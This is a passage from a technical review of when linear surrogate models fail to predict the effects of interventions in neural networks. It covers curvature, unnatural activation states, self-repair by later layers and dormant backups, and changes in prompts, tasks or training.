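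Garg and Beck argue that stronger curvature, and not just a larger displacement, explains the failures. They cite the ratio between the two groups' errors, which grew with the step, from about two to about four in one comparison. A purely quadratic error would grow sixteenfold between a quarter step and a full one in both groups, leaving the ratio unchanged, so the growing ratio suggests higher-order terms. Larger displacements could also make the ratio grow, so this evidence isn't conclusive. If higher-order terms matter, adding a quadratic term to a surrogate might not be enough.

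One can find the range of doses over which a linear surrogate holds by dividing the measured effect by the dose at several positive and negative doses. Within that range, the ratio should stay constant. The positive and negative doses need separate measurements because subtracting one output from the other, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did to measure gains, cancels any error proportional to the square of the dose.

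### States the network never reaches on its own

Some interventions cause problems even when they are small, because they create combinations of activity that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem for every swap.

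Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in Llama models. They tested steering with a difference of averages, interchange interventions in a learned subspace, and replacing the state with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes activity using a few features at a time). All three moved the states further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

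An unnatural state is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference. If a layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ changes nothing. The danger is that an unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally silent. In another of their examples, three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of natural state. The intervention adds the difference between the two classes' average states:

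| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both kinds of B into A, so it seems to work. But for the first kind, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Fitting a surrogate to natural activity gives no reason to include that unit. Without it, the surrogate predicts a score of 0 and no change of class.

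The side effects may appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal that can push the network towards a third class. At a strength of 0.8, the signal is too weak to change the class of any natural state, but it is strong enough when unit 3 is already active. Testing the intervention without the signal would therefore not reveal the side effect.

Unnatural states were also associated with failure in small classifiers. Researchers fitted 30 linear maps for interchange interventions on one group of classes, then used them on another. Maps that had produced less natural states in training were less accurate on the new classes, and the naturalness of those states explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The 30 fits came from three training methods, so differences between the methods may account for part of the relationship. Penalising unnatural states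 during fitting can reduce the problem. In one test, it cut the states' distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions remained over 99% accurate.

Before trusting a prediction, a user can check whether the altered state is farther from its nearest natural states than natural states usually are from their own nearest neighbours. In a network with ReLU units, the user can also look for units that become active only after the intervention.

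### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) is disabled. They compared the drop in a token's score with the amount the head had been adding to it directly. A smaller drop means the rest of the network made up the difference. In Pythia-1B, across a million tokens, they found this self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers. It also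 occurred in other model families, but it was rarely perfect.

Even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair, although no attention or feed-forward layer comes after them. One reason is that the model rescales the state to a standard length before computing the output. Suppose the state is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the output is the first entry after rescaling, $3/5 = 0.6$. If a head contributed 2 to the first entry before rescaling, removing the head leaves $(1, 4)$. Dividing by the old length would give an output of 0.2, but the new length is only 4.12, so the output is 0.24.

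Newer papers differ on what the rest of the compensation is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that it is already present in the intact model. Suppose a component adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.4. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. A linear surrogate that includes both paths would predict this fall exactly, because its Jacobians contain the later neuron's response. A surrogate would mispredict the fall only if it left out that response.

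*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a backup is dormant until the main component is gone. Suppose a component adds $c = 2$ to the score and a backup adds $\max(0, 1 - c)$. The backup adds nothing when $c$ is near 2, so a linear surrogate computed in the intact model can't detect it. Halving $c$ lowers the score from 2 to 1. Reducing $c$ to 0 leaves the score at 1, because the backup now adds 1, but the surrogate predicts 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first, then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging. This recovered the known backups in a circuit that completes sentences with the right name, and the paper also tests the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

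Both kinds of compensation may exist in the same model. Removing a component in stages would help tell them apart. When the effect is plotted against the fraction removed, the line is straight if another component was already opposing the removed one, and it bends if a dormant backup becomes active.

Compensation also depends on where the intervention takes place. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested the effects of skipping, repeating or swapping layers in networks that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped immediately and recovered in later layers. In one of the models, TabPFN(2.5), it typically didn't recover from changes to early layers. A surrogate fitted to interventions in later layers could therefore overestimate recovery from interventions in earlier ones.

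The clearest sign of compensation is a surrogate that predicts the state well just after the intervention but overestimates the effect on the output. Also, if removing two components together does much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, one was probably backing up the other.

### New prompts, tasks and training

A surrogate can also fail when the intervention stays the same but the conditions change. A new prompt or task input moves the network to a different trajectory, where its units may respond differently. A tanh unit, for example, has a slope of 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.42 at an input of 1. If the new condition shifts the input from 0 to 1, the same small perturbation changes the unit's output by less than half as much.

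Krause and colleagues tested how well operative dimensions found under some task conditions worked under others in the same network. Weights rebuilt from the dimensions found in one context performed poorly in the other context. Dimensions found on trials with one choice worked comparatively well on trials with the other choice. A surrogate for this task therefore needs data from both contexts, but covering both choices matters less.

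Hawes and Nolan found that their network needed more than 35 principal components to earn 99% of the rewards at speeds it hadn't encountered in training, compared with 15 at the usual speeds. The third component, which had seemed unimportant at the usual speeds, mattered at the new ones. When the agent moved at half speed, a network reduced to even the 128 strongest pieces of its weight matrix earned no rewards on uncued trials, although the full network still performed well. The smallest surrogate that works under familiar conditions is therefore likely to lack what the network uses to cope with new ones.

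Training changes a network's weights, so it can change the range over which a linear surrogate is valid. Garg and Beck trained a small attention-only transformer on number sequences, then trained it further on moderately corrupted ones. The share of positions they could corrupt before accuracy fell to 50% rose from 40% to 90%, and the linear prediction's error fell relative to the size of the displacement. This training seems to make the network more linear, but they didn't test whether a surrogate computed before the extra training would still be accurate afterwards.

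Tests of whether surrogates transfer in language models have mostly measured how well they predict activity without interventions, as in Carson and Reisizadeh's tests on new tasks and models. There seems to be no published measurement of how well a low-dimensional surrogate built before fine-tuning predicts the effects of steering afterward, or of how well a surrogate of the layers built for one task predicts those effects on another.

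Until such tests exist, the safest approach is to repeat a few of the original interventions under the new conditions and compare the surrogate's errors with those from the original test. For small pushes to a language model, this takes little compute, because one backward pass gives the true gain at every layer for a new prompt.
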